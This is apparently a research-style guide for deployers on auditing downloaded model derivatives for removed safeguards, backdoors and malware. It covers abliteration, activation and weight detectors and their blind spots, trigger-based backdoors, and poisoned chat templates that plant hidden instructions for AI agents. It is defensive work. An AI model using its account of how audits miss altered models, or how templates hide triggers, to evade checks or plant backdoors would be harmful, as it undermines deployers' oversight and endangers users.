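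Fasano and colleagues tested willingness separately. They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that result, but the distinction between ability and safeguards doesn't depend on the comparison. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), had already assessed GLM-5.2's abilities and safeguards separately. It rated the model's cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and called its performance on safeguards and security "mixed" because the safeguards allowed help with developing attacks.

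GLM-5.3 also shows a limit of comparing a copy with its original. The original combines strong abilities with weak safeguards, and an auditor who looked only for changes would pass a faithful copy of it. A deployer needs to know the copy's actual compliance rate as well as how it differs from the original, and needs some idea of what the model could do if it complied.

### What a good score leaves open

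A low compliance rate is evidence about little beyond the requests in the test. If the tutoring company had asked only about violence and self-harm, the candidate would have answered 5 requests out of 100 and the reference 2, and the company would probably have approved the candidate. Someone who removes refusals selectively can produce a model that passes routine spot checks. The choice of topics can also mislead unintentionally. Sokhansanj found that the altered models complied much less with requests for biased or discriminatory content than with other kinds, so a test made up of such requests would have understated how much the models had changed.

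If the company tests the homework helper only in English but offers it to pupils who write in Polish or Arabic, the test is weak evidence of what those pupils will see. Fine-tuning on English data may also affect refusals differently across languages. A translated set of requests would help if a speaker of each language checks the translations and the guard model can reliably label answers in that language.

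Reasoning models are harder to test because they write a reasoning trace before the final answer, and the two can differ. A model might state in the trace that it should refuse and then comply in the answer, or work out harmful instructions in the trace and then refuse. A guard model that reads both parts as one text could get either case wrong, and a test that cuts off long outputs may miss the final answer. The auditor should label the trace and the answer separately. Whether a harmful trace matters depends partly on whether the deployer shows it to users, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can read it.

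A score also applies only to the file that was tested. An uploader may publish a model at full precision alongside several quantized copies, and Kadadekar's experiments showed that testing the full-precision model doesn't establish how the copies behave. In principle, someone could design a model that refuses normally at full precision but stops refusing once a user compresses it. The company should test the exact file it will use, in the software that will run it, and test again if it changes either.

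Two models can also refuse equally often but differ in how easily they can be made to comply. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in five public models with seven to nine billion weights. They began with an ordinary test of 60 harmful requests. Gemma-2-9B-it and a hardened version of Llama 3 complied with none of them, the standard Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 3% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 15%. The fifth model, Dolphin-2.9-Llama3-8B, whose makers had removed its safeguards, complied with 73%, so this simple test was enough to identify it.

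The researchers then slightly disturbed the models' internal activations while the models answered, sometimes in a direction meant to produce compliance and sometimes in a random direction. Three of the four models with safeguards showed no clear difference between the two. The fourth, Qwen, complied with 16 of the 60 requests under the targeted disturbance and 8 under the random one, which is unlikely to be chance. Qwen had also complied most often of the four in the ordinary test, so the extra measurement mostly confirmed a weakness that test had already shown. Five models are too few to show how often models on public hubs score well but are fragile, and Jiang and colleagues make no such estimate. With only 60 requests, even the two models that refused every one could have a true compliance rate of up to 5%.

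## Detecting altered safety behaviour from weights and activations

Testing a model by its answers is slow. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, estimates that the widely used HarmBench test takes 30 to 60 minutes per model. At that rate, a single machine would need six months to a year to test the 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's survey.

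Researchers have built faster detectors that look inside a model for altered safety training. Some run prompts through the model and read its activations without generating a reply, while others read only its weights. Neither kind shows how the model will answer, so auditors would use them mainly for triage, a quick screening to decide which checkpoints need closer review. In July 2026, Hurtado combined an activation signal and a weight signal in a single audit and tested it on public checkpoints.

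### The activation gap

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) compared two Llama chat models with the untuned models they came from, and found that safety training had made the activations for safe and unsafe instructions form more clearly separate clusters. This separation may shrink if someone removes a model's refusals.

Hurtado measures it with 500 pairs of prompts. Each pair consists of a harmful request from a public test set and a harmless one on a similar topic that begins with the same verb, so that the difference between them reflects harm more than subject or wording. The measurement has four steps:

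1. Run the prompts through the reference model and record its activations at the last token, or word fragment, of each prompt, just before the model would begin its reply.
2. In each layer, subtract the average activation for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones. Scaled to a length of 1, the result is the refusal direction, r.
3. Measure how far apart the two averages lie along r, and take the mean over the middle third of the layers. This is the reference's gap.
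4. Run the same prompts through the candidate and measure its gap along the reference's directions.

In symbols, with m standing for a model's average activation in one layer,

gap = mean over the middle layers of (m_harmful − m_harmless) · r

The activation gap that the audit reports is the ratio of the two:

ρ = gap(candidate) / gap(reference)

If the reference has a gap of 20 and the candidate a gap of 2, ρ is 0.1. A value near 1 means that the candidate separates harmful from harmless prompts along the refusal direction about as well as the reference does, while a value near 0 means that this separation has almost disappeared. Because ρ is a ratio, auditors can compare it across model families whose activations differ greatly in size.

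Abliteration also shrinks activations generally, which could have produced a low ratio by itself. Hurtado checked this by rescaling all activations to the same length. In two families of abliterated models, ρ rose only from 0.04–0.24 to 0.07–0.32, so most of the loss was specific to the refusal direction.

The gap misses some alterations because it is measured along only one direction and at one point. Heretic, the automated abliteration tool, can suppress refusal along several directions at once, and a single direction captures only part of that change. In reasoning models, refusal may be determined during the reasoning trace, which comes after the point where Hurtado measures the gap.

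### The weight-recovery energy

The second signal comes from the weights alone. A layer stores its weights in matrices, which are tables of numbers. For each of the two matrices through which a middle layer passes on its results, the audit subtracts the candidate's version from the reference's to get a table of changes, ΔW.

Any such table is a sum of simpler patterns, each of which changes the layer's output in one direction only. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and so on are the sizes of these patterns, starting with the largest. The weight-recovery energy is the share of the total change that belongs to the largest pattern:

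E1 = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

If the singular values are 3, 1 and 1, then E1 = 9 / (9 + 1 + 1) = 9/11, or about 0.82. If all three were equal, E1 would be about 0.33. The audit averages E1 over every matrix it reads.

In its simplest form, abliteration removes one direction from each matrix, so nearly all of the change follows a single pattern and E1 is close to 1. E1 is also high for edits along a few directions, which is why it detects many of the Heretic models and altered reasoning models that the activation gap misses. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to spread its changes over more patterns, but an adapter can often change a matrix only through a few, even when its training data is harmless.

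E1 measures how concentrated a change is, not its purpose. Hurtado edited a model along a direction unrelated to refusal, and E1 was 1.0 even though the guard model found no unsafe answers and ρ stayed at 0.99. Hurtado also gave an abliterated model extra safety training, after which it refused every harmful request, compared with 12% without the training. E1 was again 1.0. A high E1 is therefore evidence that someone edited the weights, but the auditor needs the activation gap to judge whether the edit weakened refusal.

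### Combining the two signals

The two signals have different scales, so the audit standardises them before adding them. It subtracts the average value in a calibration set of known checkpoints and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values vary. The sign of ρ is reversed because a low gap is the suspicious result:

score = (mean ρ − ρ) / SD of ρ + (E1 − mean E1) / SD of E1

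Suppose that both signals average 0.6 in the calibration set, with standard deviations of 0.4 for ρ and 0.3 for E1. Three invented checkpoints would then score as follows:

| Checkpoint | ρ | E1 | Contribution of ρ | Contribution of E1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abliterated model | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 | 0.35 / 0.3 = 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ordinary fine-tune | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 / 0.4 = −1.00 | −0.4 / 0.3 = −1.33 | −2.33 |
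| Merge | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.3 / 0.4 = −0.75 | 0.3 / 0.3 = 1.00 | 0.25 |

The first two are easy to classify, but the merge is not, because the change in its weights is concentrated while its refusal direction looks almost intact. A model with strengthened safety could look similar, since it would score 0.33 if ρ and E1 were both 1.0. An altered model could also look similar if someone had removed its refusals along directions that ρ doesn't measure. Any threshold will therefore put some harmless models and some altered ones on the same side.

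Hurtado sets the threshold where the detection rate minus the false-positive rate is largest on the calibration set. The audit also reports ρ and E1 separately, so a person reviewing the merge would see that only the weights looked suspicious and could run a behavioural test before deciding.

### Results on public checkpoints

Hurtado evaluated the audit on 57 altered checkpoints and 37 harmlessly modified ones from four groups: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The altered set included only models that a guard model had classified as unsafe, which excluded 14 that still refused. This probably made the task easier, since partly altered models are likely to be harder to classify.

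To estimate how the audit would perform on an unfamiliar family, Hurtado repeatedly left out one group, set the threshold using the others, and tested it on the omitted group. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Signal | AUROC, all checkpoints | Altered models detected, held-out families | False positives, held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.95 (0.90–0.98) | 90% (81–96%) | 11% (3–22%) |
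| Activation gap | 0.84 (0.75–0.92) | 83% (72–91%) | 27% (14–43%) |
| Weight-recovery energy | 0.90 (0.84–0.96) | 72% (60–82%) | 11% (3–22%) |

An AUROC of 0.95 means that a randomly chosen altered checkpoint would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 95% of the time. The combined score clearly improves on the activation gap, by 0.10 (interval 0.04 to 0.18). It improves on E1 alone by 0.04 (interval 0.005 to 0.09), so the true benefit in AUROC could be very small. The benefit is clearer on held-out families, where the combined score found many more altered models than E1 did at the same false-positive rate.

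With a threshold chosen from all the checkpoints, the audit caught 53 of the 57 altered models and wrongly flagged five of the 37 others. These figures are slightly optimistic because Hurtado used the same checkpoints to set the threshold and to test it. The four missed models were ordinary abliterations. The false positives were distributed as follows:

| Harmless modification | Checkpoints | Wrongly flagged |
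|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions | 26 | 3 (12%) |
| Merging | 9 | 2 (22%) |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | 2 | 0 |

Hurtado concludes that the false positives concentrate in merges. This is plausible given how E1 works, but nine merges are too few to establish it. The false-positive rate for merges could be anywhere from about 3% to 60%.

The harmless group contained no models with strengthened safety, and Hurtado acknowledges that including some would probably have produced more false positives. It also contained no quantized copies, although these are common on hubs. Quantization makes small changes throughout a matrix, so E1 should usually be low, even when the copy has lost refusals, as many of Kadadekar's did. Detecting that loss would then depend on the activation gap, and nobody has yet shown that the audit can detect it.

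The labels came from one guard model, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. To check them, Hurtado had a second guard model, IBM's Granite Guardian, label the 59 checkpoints with available answers. The two models' labels matched for 55 of them (93%). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.78. In three of the four disagreements, the checkpoint had answered the requests without producing anything that Granite Guardian classified as harmful, so part of the difference arose because the two guard models were built to judge different things.

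Han and Takahashi's guard models often labelled the same answer differently. Agreement on whole checkpoints is easier to reach, because a few labelling mistakes rarely change a checkpoint's label. A more serious limitation is that Qwen3Guard received only the final answers, so a model that gave harmful instructions only in its reasoning trace would have counted as unaltered.

The audit also depends on having the right reference, although it can still work if the auditor picks the wrong one by mistake. When Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the untuned base model instead of the original chat model, E1 fell from 1.0 to 0.77, which was still high enough for detection. When the reference was itself abliterated, the audit missed both checkpoints Hurtado tried, so the auditor needs proof of the reference's identity. An owner who knows how the detector works can also defeat it.

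### AMS: a scan that can work without a reference

Messenger developed the Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS) at Google. Like Hurtado's activation gap, it measures how well a model separates harmful from harmless prompts. Its basic check, Tier 1, needs no reference model, so an auditor can use it without knowing a checkpoint's parent.

AMS uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts: harmful content, attempts to override a model's instructions, and requests that a model should refuse. One pair asks how to build a bomb and how to build a birdhouse. For each concept, AMS calculates

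separation = (μ₊ − μ₋) / σ

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the two kinds of prompt along the direction that joins them, and σ is the typical spread of prompts around their own average. The scanner tries the layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the model and keeps the highest separation. A model passes if its separation is above 3.5 for all three concepts. If the lowest of the three is between 2 and 3.5, the scanner gives a warning, and if it is below 2, the result is "critical".

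Tier 2 compares the model with stored measurements from a trusted original. To pass, the two models' directions must have a cosine similarity above 0.8, and their separations must differ by less than 20%. The measurements take up about 50 kilobytes, and using them means the auditor doesn't have to download the original each time. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre graphics card.

Google released the tool as open-source software in April 2026. Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026) proposed using it to screen whole registries as people upload or download models, and reported a clear difference between ordinary chat models, with separations of 3.8 to 8.4, and uncensored ones, at 1.1 to 1.3. The results that Messenger later published for 14 models are much less tidy. Six of them show why:

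| Model | Separation, harmful content | Compliance with 20 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, official chat model | 4.66 | 5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, abliterated | 4.54 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, official chat model | 5.67 | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 3.33 | 93% |
| DarkIdol, an uncensored fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B | 5.45 | 97% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, official chat model | 1.39 | 95% |

The compliance figures are rough because Messenger identified refusals by searching the first 250 characters of each answer for typical refusal phrases. Even so, the abliterated Gemma and DarkIdol clearly complied with nearly everything, and both passed Tier 1.

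DarkIdol is harder to detect. An earlier preprint, *AMS* (2026), noted that it had unexpectedly passed and suggested that it might be mislabelled, but the later behavioural test ruled that out. DarkIdol's separation stayed above 4 at every layer Messenger examined, and its refusal direction closely matched the original's, so Tier 2 missed it too. Apparently the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests but answers both, as in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

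Messenger counts the abliterated Gemma as a success for Tier 2, but the published numbers don't fully support this. At the layer AMS would normally choose, the similarity to the original was 0.83 and the separation differed by about 15%, both within the scanner's limits, so a scan with the standard settings would probably have passed the model. The similarity fell as low as 0.70 at other layers, so a scan of all layers could have flagged it.

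A stricter similarity limit would create more false alarms. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) used similar directions to identify the families of 76 derivatives and found average similarities of only 0.67 to 0.79 for ordinary merges.

AMS was most reliable for models that had never had safety training or had lost it completely. Two Llama base models and two Dolphin models, whose makers had filtered refusals out of the training data, all scored below 1.4. The official Mistral model's low score also matches its behaviour. As with GLM-5.3, comparing a copy with the original would have missed the weakness.

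Scores near the thresholds are unreliable because they are based on only 16 pairs of prompts. Messenger estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling these pairs. The typical 95% confidence interval was 3.4 wide, more than twice the width of the warning band, and 62% of the intervals included the pass mark of 3.5. Messenger also left out each model in turn, reset the thresholds using the rest, and then classified the omitted model. AMS classified 10 of the 14 models (71%) correctly. It misclassified the abliterated Gemma, DarkIdol and two others, but Messenger argues that for those two, AMS's classification matched the model's behaviour better than the model's label did.

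Hurtado also tested AMS on the larger set of public checkpoints. On held-out families, Tier 1 found 35% of the altered models with 6% false positives, and Tier 2 found 42% with 20% false positives. Hurtado was comparing AMS with a rival method, but these results are consistent with the weaknesses in Messenger's own data. They suggest that a low AMS score is a good reason to investigate a model, but a pass is only weak evidence that the model is unaltered.

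### WeightWatch: monitoring a model in use

Hurtado took the idea for E1 from WeightWatch, which Zhong and Raghunathan designed mainly to monitor models in use (*Watch the Weights*, 2025). Its usual target is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. A backdoored model might normally refuse harmful requests but answer all of them if the prompt includes a certain word.

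WeightWatch starts with the same weight difference as Hurtado's audit. From each of two matrices per layer, it takes the 20 largest patterns of change and the direction associated with each. It then runs ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and records the range of activations along each direction. WeightWatch flags any later input that produces a value outside one of these ranges, since the input may have activated something that fine-tuning added.

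Monitoring so many directions could cause false alarms. After n similar conversations, the newest has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. For t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers and 40 directions per layer has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% after 256,000 conversations.

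Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of backdoor and training method. In eight of them, WeightWatch flagged at least 93% of the replies to prompts containing a trigger, with false positives below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%, which they attribute to trigger words, including "2024" and "OpenAI", that also occurred in the ordinary conversations. Detection was much better when they repeated the test with different words. In three models trained to forget a subject, WeightWatch flagged 36% to 95% of the replies to questions about that subject.

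This is less helpful for an auditor who has to judge a checkpoint before anyone uses it. WeightWatch can't reveal a backdoor in advance if none of the calibration conversations contains the trigger, though it can show what else the fine-tuning emphasised. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular chat models and had GPT-5.1 describe the ones that gave the most extreme values along each direction. The descriptions for Qwen 2.5 mentioned emoji unusually often. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in half of its replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

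### TRACE: identifying harmful fine-tuning from weights

E1 responds similarly to safety training and to its removal. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents TRACE, a method meant to distinguish the two without running the model. TRACE is designed for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns from example requests and answers.

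The auditor first makes several fine-tunes of the trusted original. Some learn to answer harmful requests, some to refuse them, and some to do ordinary tasks such as mathematics and programming. The average weight change of the harmful group is μ_C. The average for the other two groups, with each counting equally, is μ_N. TRACE then finds the mixture of the two that best matches the unknown checkpoint's weight change:

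ΔW ≈ γ_C · μ_C + γ_N · μ_N

s = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

Neither coefficient can be negative. If the best match has γ_C = 0.3 and γ_N = 0.9, the score s is 0.25. This means that the change in the checkpoint looks more like harmful fine-tuning than the change in a checkpoint with a score of 0.1 does. It doesn't mean that a quarter of the training examples were harmful, because the scale differs between models.

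The strongest evidence comes from matched pairs of fine-tuned models. Both models in a pair learned from the same harmful requests and ordinary examples, in the same order, but one learned to answer the harmful requests and the other to refuse them. Across four model families with seven or eight billion parameters, TRACE distinguished the two with an average AUROC of 0.988. It was clearly detecting how the models had learned to respond to harmful requests, not just the presence of those requests in the training data.

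The method's accuracy depends on how much of the training data was harmful. The AUROC for distinguishing partly harmful fine-tunes from purely harmless ones was 0.72 when 1% of the examples were harmful, 0.84 at 2%, and 0.995 at 5%. These fine-tunes typically used only 100 examples, so 1% meant a single harmful one. When Bao and colleagues tried 10,000 mixed examples on Llama and Qwen, the scores still rose almost perfectly in line with the harmful share.

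Models with higher scores also tended to be easier to attack successfully, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.93, but much of this reflected differences between kinds of training. Once the researchers controlled for the kind and length of training, the correlations fell to about 0.3 for Qwen and OLMo and 0.52 for Llama, and became slightly negative for Mistral. TRACE therefore provides better evidence about what someone trained a model to do than about how easily it will comply.

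Bao and colleagues trained all of these checkpoints themselves, so the near-perfect results may not carry over to public hubs. Uploaders may combine fine-tuning with merging, quantization or reinforcement learning, none of which the evaluation covered. TRACE also requires a separate set of reference fine-tunes for each original model. Four to eight of each of the three kinds were enough, but that still means training 12 to 24 models, a third of them on harmful answers. This could be worthwhile for an original with hundreds of derivatives but probably not for one with only a few.

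### Comparing the detectors

The methods need different information and look for different changes, so their headline results are not directly comparable.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it is best suited to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Two-signal audit | Trusted reference weights, 1,000 prompts and a calibration set | Abliteration and similar concentrated edits |
| AMS, Tier 1 | 96 prompts | Missing or completely removed safety training |
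| AMS, Tier 2 | The same prompts and stored measurements from the original | Large changes in the refusal direction |
| WeightWatch | Original weights and many ordinary conversations | Inputs that activate behaviour added by fine-tuning |
| TRACE | Original weights and 12 to 24 reference fine-tunes | Fine-tuning on harmful answers |

Several detectors have also performed much worse in other researchers' tests than in their developers' own. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and reports a perfect AUROC for detecting fine-tunes with 1% harmful examples. When Bao and colleagues tried their version of the method on fine-tunes with the same harmful share, the AUROC was 0.55, barely better than guessing. The two studies may have used training sets of very different sizes, and 1% of a large set produces a much stronger signal than one example in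 100.

In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) also achieved perfect separation using summary statistics of adapter weight changes, but only among models trained by a single method. Paul cautions that each training method needs its own calibration. In Bao and colleagues' tests, detection based on such statistics had average AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.68.

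The weight patterns that WeightWatch uses did no better, at 0.57 to 0.66. That comparison is unfair to WeightWatch, since Bao and colleagues applied the calculation to different matrices and used it to classify whole checkpoints instead of inputs. In all these results, developers compared their own method with competitors'. No one has compared Hurtado's audit and TRACE on the same models, so there is no good evidence about which is more accurate. An auditor should calibrate any of these detectors on known derivatives of the relevant model family before relying on its threshold.

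### Backdoors

Both a behavioural test and a detector of lost refusals can miss a backdoored model. Bao and colleagues trained models to produce toxic text when a prompt contained a trigger word. The models did so at least 99.7% of the time with the trigger and no more than 0.5% of the time without it, so an ordinary test would have found almost nothing.

TRACE also failed at first. Its AUROC was 0.23, meaning it usually scored backdoored models lower than clean ones. After the researchers added 24 backdoored fine-tunes to the references for each original model, the AUROC rose to 0.72. An auditor can therefore improve the method for a known kind of backdoor, but this is little help against an unknown kind.

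Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tried to find backdoors without needing examples of backdoored models. A script compares the weights before and after fine-tuning and writes a one-page list of the words and word fragments that the change affects most. A large language model then reads the list and a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do, and decides whether the change includes anything else that matters for security.

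The main test used Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, with a backdoor that made it write code that sent web requests to the wrong address. The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions and correctly described the change in all 40. It wrongly flagged seven of 320 clean versions, or 2.2%. When the description listed the redirect as intended, the reviewing model flagged only one of the 47. Using this context is an advantage over a plain score, because a concentrated weight change may be what a customer ordered.

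The method was much less successful with other changes, finding none of 48 backdoored adapters and none of 12 backdoors that altered one character of an address. Bulut also gave the same reviewing model a different page, which listed how the original and fine-tuned models' likely next words differed on six example tasks. Producing the page took only six runs of each model. With it, the reviewing model detected 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters.

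## Checks on files, signatures and claimed origin

Most of the detectors above need a trusted original for comparison, and all of them require the auditor to open files that a stranger uploaded. The auditor should therefore first make sure the files are safe to open, then establish which model they contain.

### What hubs scan for

Hugging Face scans uploads automatically. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen et al., 2026) describes four checks. One searches for known malware, and another looks for code that would run when someone opens a pickle file. The security companies Protect AI and JFrog supply the other two, which look for dangerous features in model formats and for vulnerabilities in binary files.

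Protect AI has examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues across 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026). That would be 1.3% of models, but the true share is probably higher because the four million probably include several versions of many models. Hugging Face had only about 3.3 million public model repositories in November 2026.

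"Unsafe or suspicious" also covers much more than malware, since a scanner may flag a file only because it uses a function that an attacker could misuse. The Next Web reports that JFrog's scanner eliminated 96% of false positives, which suggests that earlier scans raised many false alarms. JFrog also found more than 100 models that could run any code an attacker chose.

Scanners also miss malicious files. Some attackers got past Hugging Face's pickle scanner by packing their files in a way it couldn't read. In March 2026, a repository that supposedly held a Qwen2 language model contained no real weights, only a 10-kilobyte pickle file that gave an attacker remote access to the user's computer. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) reported 108 downloads in three days. Hugging Face's scanners had either found no issue or not yet finished. The file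 size alone would have exposed the fake, since even a small language model takes up hundreds of megabytes.

Even a perfect malware scanner can't show whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Abliteration suppresses refusals by changing the values of existing weights, so the edited file has the same format and tensor shapes as the original and contains no added code. A scanner should pass it, because opening the file can't harm the computer.

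### Malware in GGUF files

Some Hugging Face repositories with GGUF files have distributed malware, although many people assume these files are as safe as safetensors files because they hold weights and metadata. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. Of the 226,310 that held GGUF files, five distributed malware, or about one in 45,000. Those five had 2,428 recorded downloads. Düzgün acknowledges that this figure counts downloads, not people, so the number of "victims" in the title is an upper limit.

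Two of the repositories came from an account named Mir2k. Their model files ended with a trojan that gives an attacker control of a Windows computer. A GGUF file lists where each table of weights begins and ends, and the software that runs the model reads only those parts, so the trojan had no effect on the model's answers. On 26 November, the uploader altered both models to begin every answer with a command that would start the trojan if a user ran it. The safetensors format prevents this kind of hiding because its loader rejects files with unexplained extra data.

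The other three repositories contained hidden instructions for AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as a command line. The instructions were to download and run a script if a user's message included a certain phrase.

Five repositories is a minimum, since Düzgün could find only those that were still online and contained a kind of attack the scanner looked for. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) lists the five, and at least four have "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names. The attackers were apparently exploiting the demand for such altered models.

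### How a chat template changes behaviour

Both attackers hid their instructions in the chat template, a small program stored with the model. Before every reply, the template assembles the conversation into the single continuous text that the model receives, with markers that show where the system prompt, the user's message and the answer begin. A GGUF file contains the template in its metadata, while a safetensors model has it in a separate file.

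A template can add text that the user never sees, either every time or only when a message contains a trigger phrase. The weights stay the same. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* drew attention to the danger in July 2025, and Fogel and colleagues later measured it on 18 models from seven families. When a prompt contained the trigger, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Without the trigger, they found no measurable change.

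The researchers also tested three models as agents. The hidden instructions took control in 61%, 69% and 19% of cases when the trigger was present, compared with at most 0.8% without it. The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The platform's scans raised no warning because none of the four checks examines the instructions in a template.

Templates can also change which requests a model refuses. Fogel and colleagues review *ChatBug*, an earlier study in which templates that didn't match the training format led models to answer requests they would otherwise have refused. In their own experiment, they added safety instructions to both the template and the system prompt. Refusals of harmful requests rose by an average of 12.5%, and the models still answered every harmless request in the test.

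Two copies with identical weights can therefore have different compliance rates, and a detector that reads only weights would find no difference. The tutoring company should run its behavioural tests with the template it will use, and repeat them if the template changes.

### Surveys and comparisons of templates

An earlier survey of GGUF templates, reported in Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time*, found nothing malicious. Hodgkinson conducted it for the data-analysis company Splunk in January 2026, when Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models. Downloading them all was impractical, so Hodgkinson's program fetched only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, where the metadata is. Removing duplicates and minor variations left about 50 templates to inspect. Hodgkinson also compared the templates shown on repository pages with those inside the files. The differences were mostly matters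 of style or adjustments for other software.

This is good evidence that malicious templates were rare, but it doesn't show that there were none. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in Hugging Face's GGUF files. The number can hardly have grown sixtyfold in three months, so Hodgkinson probably grouped many slightly different templates together. A malicious addition can take fewer than ten lines in a template of several hundred, so this kind of grouping could hide it. The survey also came ten months before Düzgün's discoveries.

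A deployer can extract the template from a downloaded file and compare it line by line with the publisher's version. Fogel and colleagues consider this impractical at scale because organisations often edit templates for good reasons, such as adding their own system prompt, and a strict comparison would flag every edit. That objection matters much less to the tutoring company, which has one model to check and can read the lines that differ.

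The researchers propose that hubs scan for templates that check the user's message for a specific phrase and then add system instructions. This would have flagged both of the poisoned files they considered. But they designed the rules knowing how those files worked, and they acknowledge that a careful attacker could disguise the pattern.

### The fake OpenAI repository

In May 2026, malware posing as an OpenAI model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. An account named Open-OSS published a repository under the name of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, with a nearly identical model card that linked to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script included in the repository. On Windows computers, the script downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

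HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository gained about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The security company considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that matched one of two automatic patterns, such as a first and last name followed by three digits.

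HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical malicious script in six repositories from another account. That account had uploaded them on 24 April, almost two weeks earlier, under names that suggested popular models from Qwen, DeepSeek and others. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

The attacker didn't need to change a model to do any of this. A check for altered weights could have passed while a script in the same repository infected the auditor's computer. The attacker could fake or copy the download count, trending position and model card, which all suggested a genuine release. The account name was the only visible clue that OpenAI hadn't published the repository.

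### What each kind of evidence proves

The tutoring company's homework helper is a quantized copy of a merged model, so its history involves a developer and three uploaders. The company can use several kinds of evidence, each to check a different aspect of that history.

A file hash is a short code calculated from the contents of a file. With SHA-256, the usual method, changing a single bit produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If a file's hash matches a trusted value, the file is exactly the one that value describes. Finding a trusted value is harder. A hash copied from the page that offers the file can show that the download arrived intact, but not who made it, because an impostor's page would also display a correct hash for the impostor's file.

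Hashes also help to recognise files that are known to be malicious. By 29 November 2026, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories that Düzgün found. KIberblick then looked up a model from one of the same uploaders on Ollama, another service that distributes models. The hash in Ollama's listing matched that of a malicious file, so KIberblick could identify the file without downloading it. Ollama was still offering the model, which had been downloaded 173 times there.

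Hugging Face gives each saved state of a repository its own identifier, and a deployer can pin a state by requesting it instead of the latest one. The deployer then installs the same file it tested, even if the uploader has since replaced it. In the Mir2k case, pinning a version from before 26 November would have avoided the altered template but not the trojan, which was already in the file.

The "base model" field on a model card proves only that the uploader named a certain parent. An uploader can easily enter a false name, and an honest one can make a mistake or leave out a step. The field is still useful because it gives the auditor a specific claim to test.

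A publisher's signature is stronger evidence. The publisher signs the files with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these files. This is a form of attestation, or verifiable proof of which model a set of weights is. It works only if the company knows that the public key belongs to the publisher, because anyone could create a pair of keys, call them OpenAI's and sign a fake model.

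A signature also does not show how a model behaves, because developers and uploaders can sign any model, including one that has never refused a request or one that has been abliterated. If the uploader who quantized the homework helper signs the file, the company learns who published it but must still trust the uploader's account of how it was made.

### Model signing and its adoption

Signing is well established for ordinary software but new for models. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a common standard called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), from Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA, presented it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

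The signing software hashes each file and signs the list of hashes, so one signature can cover the weights, the settings and the chat template. The standard works with any model format. OpenSSF describes three ways to handle keys: an ordinary key pair, a self-signed certificate, or Sigstore, a service that can link a signature to an existing online identity.

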